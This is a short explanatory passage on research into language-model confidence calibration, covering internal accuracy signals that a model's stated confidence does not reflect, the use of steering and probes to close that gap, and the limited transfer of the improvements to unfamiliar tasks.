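A language model may contain better information about its accuracy than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal of accuracy that stated confidence did not reflect. Adjusting the model's activity so that its stated confidence matched this signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. But a signal learned on one kind of question may not work on another. *Confidence Before Answering* found that probes, small classifiers trained to read such signals, could improve calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains did not reliably carry over to programming and factual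 questions.

Training a model to report its confidence has had some success on unfamiliar inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to estimate their confidence before reasoning and again afterwards. On science and trivia questions, this gave lower calibration error than the best single-estimate method, at both 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The estimates still differed from the models' actual accuracy, and the paper describes calibration on unfamiliar tasks as a remaining challenge.
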